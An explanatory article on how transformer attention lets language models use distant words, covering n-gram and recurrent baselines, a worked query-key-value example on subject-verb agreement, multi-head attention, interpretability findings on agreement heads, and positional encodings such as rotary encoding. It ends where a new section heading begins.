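# How transformer attention lets language models use distant words, and what "next-word predictor" leaves out

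## Next-token prediction and the problem of distant words

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by picking a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central part is attention, a calculation that compares the current point in a text with the words before it and draws information from some of them.

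The right next word often depends on a word much further back. This is an old difficulty in language modelling, and attention deals with it. For example, the opening "The keys to the old cabinet by the door" can continue with "are" but not "is", because the subject is "keys". Yet "keys" is eight words before the verb, and two singular nouns, "cabinet" and "door", are closer. A program that matches the verb to the nearest noun will wrongly choose "is". Linguists call these misleading nouns agreement attractors. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg used a shorter version of this sentence to test language models in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016).

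### Tokens, vectors, layers and the loss

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared English and German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Common words usually get their own token, while rare words are split into several, down to single letters if necessary. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) notes that, because of this splitting, new text never contains an unknown token. For simplicity, we count each word of the example as one token, which makes nine.

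The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the standard version of the 2017 transformer). These numbers are among the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Unlike plain words, two vectors can be close to each other. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, a training sentence about a cat walking on the sidewalk also raises the probability of the same sentence about a dog. Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* traces this idea in language modelling to a 2003 paper by Bengio and colleagues.

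The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to revise every token's vector. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which form the probability distribution over the next token. In the example, the model might give 0.25 to "are", 0.03 to "is", and the rest to "were", "that", "had" and thousands of others.

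Such a network is a pattern detector in the sense that its weights make certain numbers in the vectors rise when the input has a certain feature, such as a plural noun. Later layers compute with those numbers, so they can respond to patterns built from simpler ones, such as a plural noun whose verb has not yet appeared.

Training needs only existing text. At every position the model produces its distribution, and the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log p. If the next token is "are" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At p = 1 the loss is zero, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.61. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

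There is a reason for the logarithm. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(w₁ … w_T) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(w_T | w₁ … w_{T−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so lowering the total loss is the same as raising the probability of the training text. Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is e raised to that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token were picked at random from four equally likely options.

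Language models produce text one token at a time because there are too many possible sequences to predict a whole one directly. *Language models and the Transformer*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, shows that 20,000 words can form 160 quadrillion four-word sequences, whereas a model that predicts one word needs only 20,000 outputs. The chapter also includes a small model of Shakespeare's text with about four million weights. It works on single characters, and after twenty passes over the data it predicts the next one correctly around 70% of the time. If the programmer lets information from later characters leak in during training, accuracy jumps above 99%, but the model can no longer write anything because those characters don't exist yet when it generates text. A model that writes from left to right therefore has to learn to predict each token from only the tokens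 before it.

Everything so far applies to any neural language model, and chatbots then go through further training. Designs differ in how information from earlier tokens reaches the point where the model predicts the next one.

### Counting runs out of data

The oldest method of estimating the probability that "are" follows a certain opening is to count every occurrence of the opening in a large collection of text and calculate the share that continue with "are". But a nine-word opening about an old cabinet may never occur in the collection. Jurafsky and Martin note that even the entire web is too small for counting whole sentences, since people keep making new ones.

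So the n-gram model predicts each word from only the n − 1 words before it. Adding even one or two words of context helps a good deal. For models built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity on new articles of 962 using word frequencies alone, 170 using one preceding word, and 109 using two. These correspond to losses of about 6.9, 5.1 and 4.7 nats per word.

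In the example, a 5-gram model, for years the usual size, predicts the verb from only "cabinet by the door", where both nouns are singular. The model would need 9-grams to include "keys", and the number of possible sequences becomes enormous long before that length. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 844 million two-word sequences and 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. In a 4-gram model trained on his works, only seven words can follow "It cannot be", and one of the sentences the model produces is a line copied from *King John*.

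More data helps less than one might hope. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an index that can count sequences of any length and tested it on 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. For each position in a test document, their method takes the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the data and counts what came next. The median n was 7, so the typical match covered six preceding tokens. In the example, those six would be "the old cabinet by the door", which still leaves out "keys". The counts picked the right next token 29% of the time with n fixed at 5, and 47% with n unlimited. Accuracy rose above 75% where a match of fifteen or more tokens existed, so long context is useful, but most text has no match that long.

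Linzen and colleagues add an objection that more data would not resolve. A writer can put any number of words between a subject and its verb, so for any fixed n, some sentences will separate the two by more than n words.

### Recurrent networks carry a summary forward

A recurrent network has no fixed limit of this kind. It reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector, its state, which it updates at each step from the old state and the new token:

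h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the vector of the token at step t, and h_t is the state after reading it. The state is the same size after nine tokens as after nine thousand. In the example, the information that the subject is plural enters the state at "keys" and must survive seven more updates, two of which bring in singular nouns, before the model predicts the verb. *Deep Learning with Python* compares this to finishing a book and then working entirely from memory.

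Researchers disagreed about how well this works. Linzen and colleagues trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network with learned gates that control what the state keeps, using a state of only 50 numbers. When they trained it directly to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, it was wrong in just 0.83% of Wikipedia sentences, but in 17.6% of those with four attractors between the subject and the verb. They found that one of the 50 numbers tracked whether the subject was singular or plural across a phrase such as "the toys of the boy". In longer and more complex clauses, that signal faded and the prediction failed.

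The same type of network did much worse when Linzen and colleagues trained it only to predict the next word. They also tested a Google language model with about a billion weights, among the best of its day, and it chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of cases with a single attractor. They concluded that next-word prediction was too weak a training signal for this kind of grammar. A likely reason is that hard cases are rare. They estimated that a model could predict the correct form of about 95% of verbs from the sequence of preceding nouns, without any grasp of sentence structure, so it can get the rest wrong and still have a low loss.

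That conclusion has not held up well. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes a 2018 study by Gulordava and colleagues in which LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction reached high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Recurrent networks can evidently retain the information that a noun is plural across a sentence, but they have more trouble when the state has to hold much more than that.

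Translation showed this most clearly. In the standard neural system of 2014, one recurrent network encoded the source sentence as a fixed-length vector, and a second network generated the translation from that vector. Gundersen quotes Cho and colleagues, who found that year that translation quality fell quickly as source sentences grew longer. They suspected that the vector was too small to hold a long sentence.

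### Looking back at every source word

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced the single vector with one vector for every source word. Two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, produce these vectors, so each covers a word and its surroundings. Before writing each word of the translation, the system scores all the source vectors against the current state of the network that writes the translation. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and gives that network the weighted sum of the source vectors.

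A small network computes the scores and is trained with the rest of the system to reduce the loss, so nobody has to specify which words correspond. The resulting attention weights often made sense to a human reader. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, which puts the noun first, it put the weight on "Area" to produce "zone" and then moved back one word at a time. For "the man", it spread the weight over both words, which is useful because the French article depends on the noun that follows.

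Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation systems with and without attention on the same English–French data, for about five days each. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches human reference translations. The system without attention scored 17.82, and the system with attention scored 26.75. The older design's scores fell sharply on long sentences, while the better of the two attention systems showed no drop even at 50 words or more. An attention system trained only on sentences of up to 30 words also beat the older design trained on sentences of up to 50.

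In one of their examples, the source sentence defines a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The older system, which had no attention, translated the first half well but replaced this ending with a phrase about the state of someone's health.

Moses, a conventional system that used a table of phrases, still scored 33.30 on the full test. The attention system caught up only on sentences without rare words outside its vocabulary, where a version trained longer scored 36.15 against Moses's 35.63. The 2014 paper therefore made a strong case that the fixed vector had been a bottleneck, but its system was not yet the best translator.

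### The transformer removes recurrence

Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention to recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention and removed the recurrence. In every layer of their transformer, the tokens of a text attend directly to one another. The original transformer had two halves of six layers each, one that processes the input and one that generates the output. In the output half, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

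One of the reasons Vaswani and colleagues gave for preferring attention to recurrence is that it shortens the path information must travel between distant tokens. In a recurrent layer, information passes through every token in between, so the longest path grows in proportion to the length of the text. In an attention layer, any two positions are one step apart, however long the text is. From "keys" to "door", the last token before the verb, the recurrent path has seven steps and the attention path has one. Across ten thousand tokens, the recurrent path has roughly ten thousand steps and the attention path still has one. Path length also matters during training, because when the network predicts the wrong verb, the correction has to travel back along the same path to adjust how the network processes "keys". Vaswani and colleagues cited earlier research for the claim that shorter paths make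 links between distant tokens easier to learn.

The argument is sound, but it shows only what the design permits. A one-step path from "keys" to the verb exists in every transformer, including one with random weights that makes no use of it. Vaswani and colleagues did not isolate the effect of path length in any of their experiments. They acknowledged that a weighted sum blurs the vectors that go into it, and countered this by running several attention calculations side by side in each layer. Comparing all positions with one another also takes a lot of computation in long texts.

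What they did measure was translation. These were the main results in BLEU, next to the best earlier systems in their comparison, which were ensembles (several networks whose predictions the researchers combined):

| System | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 |
| Best convolutional ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 |
| Large transformer, single model | 28.4 | 41.8 |

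The German result was a clear advance. The French result is less certain because the paper's discussion of results gives 41.0 instead of 41.8, and 41.0 would put the transformer slightly below both ensembles. Either score is higher than that of every earlier single model in the comparison.

The difference in computation was larger. The large transformer trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and by the paper's estimates it needed about a fiftieth of the computation of the convolutional ensemble for French. A recurrent network must finish one token before it starts on the next, whereas a transformer in training can process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits graphics processors far better. Gundersen thinks the real achievement of 2017 was that attention modelled language well enough and was efficient enough to scale up.

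Later grammar tests give that reading some support. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) gave language models pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checked which sentence received the higher probability. On subject-verb agreement, where guessing would score 50%, a 5-gram model scored 60.3%, an LSTM 80.1%, GPT-2 (a transformer from OpenAI) 89.0% and individual people 90.9%. But another transformer, Transformer-XL, scored 76.0%, below the LSTM, so a one-step path to the subject did not guarantee the right verb. The models differed in size and training data as well as design, so the scores don't show how much attention contributed to GPT-2's lead.

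## How an attention head weighs earlier words

Every token in a transformer has a running vector, which researchers call its residual stream. Each layer calculates something from these vectors and adds the result to them. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In each layer, an attention step comes first, and then a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. Attention is therefore the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another.

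An attention head is one copy of the attention calculation, with its own weights, and a layer runs many heads side by side. For example, after the text "The keys to the old cabinet by the door", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "door", the last token. Before the first layer, that vector holds nothing about "keys". For the model to give "are" a higher probability than "is" because the subject is plural, attention has to bring that information from "keys" to "door".

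Real heads often use 64 or 128 numbers per vector. To keep the arithmetic short, the example below uses four invented numbers per vector and four of the nine tokens: "keys", "cabinet", "by" and "door".

### Queries, keys and values

The head multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices of weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V. This gives three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

q = xW_Q, k = xW_K, v = xW_V

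To update the vector at "door", the head compares the query of "door" with the keys of "door" and every earlier token. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head adds to the vector at "door". Current models rescale each vector to a standard size before the head uses it, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

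Each number in a query, key or value is a weighted sum of all the numbers in x. Breeden (2026), in *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models*, treats each sum as a feature detector, which gives a high number when x has a certain feature. In the example, suppose the first number in a key is high for a noun still without its verb, the second for any noun, and the third for a preposition. (The numbers in a trained model rarely have such clear meanings.) The key of "keys" is then (1.5, 1, 0, 0) and the key of "cabinet" is (0, 2, 0, 0). The word "cabinet" can be a subject, so its key starts with zero only because earlier layers have added to its vector that here it belongs to the phrase "to the old cabinet". A head like this one therefore could not work in the first layer.

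Breeden gives two reasons why the head needs three matrices instead of comparing the vectors x directly. First, a direct comparison is symmetric, so it cannot express a one-way relation such as that between a subject and its verb, and it would also tend to favour tokens that resemble the current one. For example, "door" resembles "cabinet" more than it resembles the subject of a sentence. Second, the features that make a token relevant may differ from the information it should pass on. "Keys" is relevant here because it is a subject without a verb, but the information the model needs from it is that it is plural.

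### From scores to weights

The head scores each key by taking its dot product with the query, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The query at "door" is (4, 2, 0, 0), so the score for "keys" is 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 8. The head then divides every score by √d, where d is how many numbers a key contains. Here d is 4, so it divides by 2.

The causal mask then removes all tokens later than the current one. There are none when the model is writing, but in training the text continues after "door", and the model processes all its positions at once. Without a mask, the head could simply copy the next token, the same kind of leak that ruins the small Shakespeare model. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which the next step turns into weights of exactly zero. Because of the mask, information moves only from earlier tokens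 to later ones, so the vectors at "keys" are the same whether the text continues with a cabinet or a piano.

Finally, softmax turns the scores into weights. It is the same function that produces the model's probabilities for the next token. For the scaled scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight of token j is

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the mask leaves in. For the query at "door", the whole calculation looks like this:

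| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e^(scaled score) | Weight | Value (plural, singular) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (1.5, 1, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.83 | (1, 0) |
| cabinet | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| by | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | (0, 0) |
| door | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 | (0, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 65.71, and 54.60 is 83% of that. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so adding 10 to every score would leave the weights the same. "Keys" scores 2 higher than "cabinet" after scaling, so its weight is e² (about 7.4) times as large. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so even "by", which has nothing to do with the choice of verb, gets 2%.

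### What the head delivers

The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The values in the table mark a plural noun with (1, 0) and a singular noun with (0, 1), leaving out two further numbers that are zero for all four tokens:

0.83 × (1, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 1) + 0.02 × (0, 0) + 0.04 × (0, 1) = (0.83, 0.15)

So the output is mostly plural, with some singular mixed in from "cabinet" and "door". Another matrix, W_O, converts the output back to the full length of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the vector at "door". That vector still contains what it held before, but now also carries a plural signal, which later layers can use to raise the score of "are" and lower that of "is".

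If the subject changes to "key", and this head's queries and keys don't depend on whether a noun is singular or plural, the weights stay the same. Only the value changes, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output becomes (0, 0.98). Elhage and colleagues centre their account on this separation. The matrices W_Q and W_K together determine which tokens a head draws on, while W_V and W_O together determine what it moves and how that affects the destination. In a real head, the same feature of a token can influence both.

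Since the weights are positive and add up to 1, one can read them as probabilities, such as an 83% chance that "keys" is the right source. The output would then be the expected value under those probabilities. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out the statistical assumptions under which this reading is exactly right. Even under those assumptions, the average is the best estimate only in that it minimizes expected squared error, and it may still lack information the model needs to predict the next token. It is not yet known when trained models meet the assumptions, so for now the probability reading is only an interpretation of the formula.

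### The formula

Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all tokens at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q is a table with one row per token, containing that token's query. K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. The small T means that K's rows become columns. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a square table of scores, in which row i, column j is the dot product of query i and key j. The division by √d applies to every entry. Softmax works on each row separately and makes it add up to 1. Multiplying by V produces one row per token, which is the weighted sum of the values for that token.

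A language model applies the mask after the division and before the softmax, though the formula does not show it. Four tokens give 16 scores, and the mask removes the six that would link a token to a later one. The first token, "keys", keeps only its score with itself, which the softmax turns into a weight of 1.

Training sets the matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which then stay fixed. The model calculates new attention weights from the vectors of each text, so it doesn't need a stored rule for every arrangement of words. In "The cabinet with the keys by the door", the same matrices could give "cabinet" the high score because it is the noun whose verb is still to come, and the head would deliver a singular signal.

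The score of "keys" depends on its key and the query at "door", not on how many tokens separate them. If a thousand words came between the two but their vectors stayed the same, the score would still be 8. The weight could fall, however, because every additional token adds a term to the sum that softmax divides by. The mask distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones but doesn't take account of how far away they are. As Breeden notes, shuffling the tokens would only put the same scores in a different order. That would be a serious defect in a language model, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. Transformers therefore supply information about position in other ways.

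### Why the scores are divided by √d

Long vectors tend to give large dot products, simply because there are more products to add up. To see by how much, suppose that the numbers in a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sets out the proof. The dot product is

q · k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q_d k_d

Each product has mean 0, because the mean of q₁k₁ is the mean of q₁ times the mean of k₁, and both are 0. Its variance is the mean of q₁² times the mean of k₁², which is 1 × 1 = 1. The variances of independent terms add up, so the sum of the d products has variance d and standard deviation √d. Dividing the dot product by √d brings the variance back to 1, however many components the vectors have.

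With 64 numbers per key, the standard deviation of an unscaled score is 8. Suppose there are two tokens with scores 8 apart. Softmax gives them weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Scaling divides the scores by 8, so they are 1 apart and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

Scaling the scores matters most for training. With two tokens, a token's weight a changes with its score at a rate of a(1 − a). This rate is about 0.2 for the scaled scores and about 0.0003 for the unscaled ones, nearly 600 times smaller. Without scaling, training would therefore barely correct a head that starts with random parameters and happens to put almost all its weight on the wrong token.

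Vaswani and colleagues only suspected this. Earlier researchers had found that, with long keys, unscaled dot products did worse than additive attention, the scoring method of the 2014 translation system. Vaswani and colleagues preferred dot products because they are much faster on existing hardware, so they added the division to remove the disadvantage.

The proof applies to random vectors, but training can make queries and keys longer. In the example, doubling the query to (8, 4, 0, 0) cancels the division by 2 and raises the weight of "keys" from 0.83 to 0.98. Doubling the key of "cabinet" instead gives "keys" and "cabinet" equal weights of 0.48. According to *QUEST* (2026), the length of a query controls how sharply a token concentrates its weight, and a longer key can draw weight towards its token and away from the others. Query and key lengths can drive each other up during training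 until nearly all the weight sits on a few tokens and training becomes unstable. Researchers have seen scores grow this way in large image transformers, despite the division by √d.

One remedy is to fix the lengths of the query and key vectors. *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on small language models, rescales every query and key to a standard length before taking the dot product, so the scores can't grow just because the vectors do. It then multiplies the scores by a single number that the model learns.

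### Why several heads run in parallel

For each token, a head produces one set of weights and one weighted sum. This is a tight limit because the model may need several kinds of information at "door". The subject's number helps it choose between "are" and "is", but "old" and "cabinet" may be more useful for predicting the kind of text and the words that will follow. A single head would have to spread its weight over all of these words and mix their information into one sum, while several heads can each use different weights.

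Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. They divided the 512 numbers of the model's vectors evenly, so that each head had queries, keys and values of 64 numbers, and eight small heads took about as much computation as one large head. They also tested other ways of dividing the same total, measuring English–German translation quality in BLEU on their development data:

| Heads per layer | Numbers per key | BLEU |
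|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 |

Several heads scored higher than one, but by less than a point, and 32 heads scored lower than eight, probably because their keys were shorter. When Vaswani and colleagues kept eight heads and cut the keys from 64 numbers to 16, the score fell from 25.8 to 25.1. They thought this suggested that judging whether two tokens match is not easy, and that a more elaborate function than a dot product might do it better.

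The 2017 transformer combines its heads' outputs by placing them end to end in one long vector and multiplying it by the output matrix W_O. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to cutting W_O into blocks, one for each head, multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the results. Each head therefore makes a separate addition to the residual stream, so researchers can remove or replace one head's contribution and observe what happens to the prediction.

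GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), shows how large this design had become within three years. The largest version had 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads. Each head's keys had 128 numbers, while the residual stream had 12,288 (96 × 128). These sizes imply that a head's four matrices held about 6.3 million weights, and that all the heads together held about 58 billion, a third of the model's 175 billion.

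Keeping each head small also greatly reduces the number of parameters. A head's scores depend only on the product of W_Q and W_K. In GPT-3, learning that product directly as one unrestricted matrix would take 151 million parameters, while the two narrow matrices take 3.1 million. The drawback is that a head can compare words using only 128 numbers for each word.

The heads start with different random weights, and training adjusts all of them to reduce the same loss, without anyone assigning them tasks. According to Breeden, they specialize because a head that duplicates another does little to improve the predictions. Some heads in trained models follow relations that linguists would recognize, such as the one between a pronoun and its noun, but others follow patterns with no obvious name.

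### The heads that carry the plural in real models

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the heads that handle subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, an open language model with 16 layers of eight heads. They used pairs of sentences with the same form as the example here, where "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". They ran the model on one sentence but replaced the output of a single head with its output from the other. If that head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should now lean towards the wrong verb.

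One head in layer 13 had by far the largest effect. Replacing its output shifted the model's preference between the verbs 68% as much as changing the subject itself did. Replacing its output with the head's average output removed 67% of the preference for the correct verb. The next most important head scored 14%. Yao and colleagues then searched the 256 numbers of the main head's value output and found that a single direction accounted for essentially the whole effect. The plural and singular marks in the worked example are therefore a fair simplification of what this head moves.

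The weights in the example are less realistic, because only part of the real head's effect came straight from the subject. About half as much came from the preposition, such as "near" or "behind". Both sentences in a pair have the same preposition, so earlier layers must already have copied the subject's number to it. The model got 94.8% of the pairs right, and its mistakes occurred where the noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does from "keys".

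The same study supports the view that heads have no assigned tasks. Early in training, when pythia-1b already got 99% of the pairs right, a head in layer 15 contributed most to this result, but the head in layer 13 later became the main contributor. Yao and colleagues also examined ten training runs of a smaller model, with the same design but different random seeds, and all ten ended with a different leading head.

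Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a similar head in Google's Gemma 2B that also signals the subject's number along a single direction. When they took this direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones, the model switched from singular to plural verbs. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. Two other Gemma models had a head with the same function.

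Yet this head spreads its weight broadly over the sentence, while another, less influential head concentrates on the subject noun. In the English test sentences, a clause beginning with "that" separated the subject from its verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that, in the middle layers, "that" and the verb after it had already received information from the subject. The head could therefore pick up the subject's grammatical number from several places at once.

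## How word order and distance enter the calculation

Attention scores don't depend on the distance between words, so a one-layer model would make the same prediction after "dog bites man." as after "man bites dog.", if the full stop counts as a token. At the full stop, a head would give each word the same weight in both texts and so produce the same sum.

With a second layer, the mask makes the two texts distinguishable. It hides the later tokens from "bites", so a first-layer head there can draw on "dog" in one text and on "man" in the other. The vector at "bites" therefore differs between the texts, and a second-layer head at the full stop can detect that difference. Without the mask, every token would draw on the same unordered set in every layer, and no number of layers would distinguish the texts.

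*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) tested how well a model can do when the causal mask is its only source of information about word order. Among models with 1.3 billion weights trained on the same text, the one without positional encodings reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for one with a learned vector for each position and 12.51 for the best method tested. For models trained to fill in missing tokens, which had no causal mask, leaving out positional encodings raised the perplexity from about 4 to 147.

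The model with only the mask used word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the model's average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. They suggest that such a model effectively counts the tokens the mask leaves visible. A head could do this by spreading its weight evenly. With n visible tokens, the first one gets a weight of 1/n, so the strength of its signal in the output indicates n.

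Explicit position information still makes training easier. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without it on 16 billion tokens, and the model without it had higher loss throughout. They attribute this to the start of training, when all token vectors are nearly alike and attention heads spread their weight almost evenly. Without position information, heads then develop a preference for, say, the previous token only slowly.

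### The encoding of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of 512 numbers to each token's vector before the first layer. At position p, these numbers are

sin(p / 10000^(2i/512)) and cos(p / 10000^(2i/512)), for i = 0 to 255

The fastest of these waves repeats about every six tokens and the slowest about every 63,000. For any fixed distance, the same linear function converts a position's vector into the vector that many tokens away, so Vaswani and colleagues expected that heads could easily learn to attend a certain number of tokens back. A learned table of position vectors gave nearly identical translation results, but they kept the waves because these might also work on texts longer than those in training. GPT-3 used a learned table, which has no vectors for positions after its last row.

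### Turning the query and the key

Most open models now use rotary position encoding, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced. It rotates the queries and keys instead of changing the token vectors.

Suppose that queries and keys have only two numbers each, so that each is an arrow in a plane. The query has length |q| and points at angle α, and the key has length |k| and points at angle β. Their dot product is |q| |k| cos(α − β). Rotary encoding turns a query at position m by the angle mθ and a key at position n by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle. Turning an arrow doesn't change its length, so the new dot product is

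|q| |k| cos((α + mθ) − (β + nθ)) = |q| |k| cos((α − β) + (m − n)θ)

The score now depends on the positions m and n only through their difference. In "The keys to the old cabinet by the door", "keys" is token 2 and "door" is token 9, so the rotation contributes 7θ. If a thousand tokens come before the phrase, the positions become 1,002 and 1,009, and the rotation still contributes 7θ.

For example, let θ be 10 degrees, and let both arrows have length 1 and point the same way before turning. A key three tokens back, such as that of "cabinet", then scores cos 30° = 0.87, and one seven tokens back scores cos 70° = 0.34. This head gives nearby tokens higher scores. If α − β is −70 degrees instead, the score is highest seven tokens back. Training sets the matrices that produce α and β, so a head can learn to give its highest scores at a particular distance.

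In a real head, queries and keys have many more numbers. Rotary encoding splits them into pairs and rotates each pair at its own rate, and the head adds up the pairs' dot products. The values aren't rotated, so distance affects how much weight a token gets but not the information it contributes.

*Rotary embeddings*, a post by the open research group EleutherAI, compares rotary encoding with older methods in models of about 1.4 billion weights. After training on about 8 billion tokens, the loss was 2.173 with rotary encoding, 2.240 with a learned position table and 2.223 with learned adjustments to the attention scores for each distance.

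### Fast and slow pairs

For keys of d numbers, pair i turns by this angle, in radians, at each token:

θ_i = b^(−2i/d), for i = 0 to d/2 − 1

The designer chooses the base b. Mistral-7B, an open model trained on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, has keys of 128 numbers and a base of one million. Its fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a full turn about every six tokens, while its slowest pair takes about five million tokens to complete one.

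A single rotation rate would not be enough. The fastest pair makes almost exactly seven turns over 44 tokens, so it gives a key 44 tokens back nearly the same score as one at the query's own position. Slower pairs can distinguish those two positions, but they rotate so little from one token to the next that they can't distinguish neighbouring positions.

In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) show that these two jobs conflict in long texts. Over thousands of tokens, the contribution of the fast pairs rises and falls almost like random noise. This can reverse a head's preference, so that a query about a country scores "chair" above "France" only because of their positions. Relying more on slow pairs keeps the preference stable, but then moving a key by one token hardly changes its score. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given preference between two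 keys will have at least one of these problems beyond some length. The proof covers a single head in a single layer, so a whole model can still divide the two jobs between heads.

### What the slow pairs do in Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that the 15 slowest of Mistral-7B's 64 pairs turn by less than about a radian across the whole trained length. If a query and a key match on one of these pairs, they still roughly match at any distance within that length. Over 200 tokens, 39 pairs turn by less than about a radian.

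These 15 pairs accounted for 59% of the score between a query and a distant key, compared with 23% if all pairs had contributed equally. The 59% figure comes from a single document of about 8,000 tokens, with keys at least 1,000 tokens back. Oskin then removed the other 49 pairs from every key more than 1,024 tokens old. Over seven documents, the loss rose by an average of only 0.032 nats, which raised perplexity by about 3%.

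Keeping the 15 fastest pairs instead raised the loss by 6.85 nats, enough to ruin the predictions. When heads have nothing useful to retrieve, they place much of their weight on an attention sink, usually the first token. With only the fast pairs left, the sink's share of the weight fell from 46% to 0.05%. Oskin attributes the damage to that drop, so the result doesn't mean that the slow pairs hold 200 times as much useful information.

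Oskin tested this more directly by changing the positions themselves. Because rotations add up, rotating a stored key further gives exactly the key it would have had at another position. In texts of 32,000 tokens, he moved all the distant keys to a single position just beyond the most recent 8,192 tokens. The loss was 2.1863 nats, compared with 2.1857 when the keys kept their original positions, and the model still found codes hidden in the distant text. He concludes that the model matches a distant passage by its content, largely regardless of its exact position.

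According to Oskin, the model can still tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" in a distant passage because the keys and values already contain the order. When the model processes "man", heads in the first layers draw on the token just before it and add information about "bites" to the vector at "man". Later layers compute their keys and values from that vector, so these carry a trace of the word order even when the passage is far back. The preposition that picks up the subject's number in pythia-1b is another example of this kind of copying.

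Part of the evidence for this comes from the model's weights. Oskin looked at 248 heads that use information earlier heads wrote into keys. For 167 of them, the strongest source was a head in the first two layers, and those source heads put 49% of their attention on the previous token, against about 2% for heads in general. He inferred the link from the weights and did not block the copying to see whether the order was lost. In another test, he gave all distant keys the same position and asked the model which of two distant mentions came first. It answered 30 of 40 questions correctly, so some but not all of the order survives.

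Wu and colleagues found that retrieval tasks suffered mainly because neighbouring positions were poorly separated, which seems to contradict Oskin. But their measure changes only the distance between fixed query and key vectors, so it misses any information about order that earlier layers have already written into those vectors.

### Why models fail beyond their trained length

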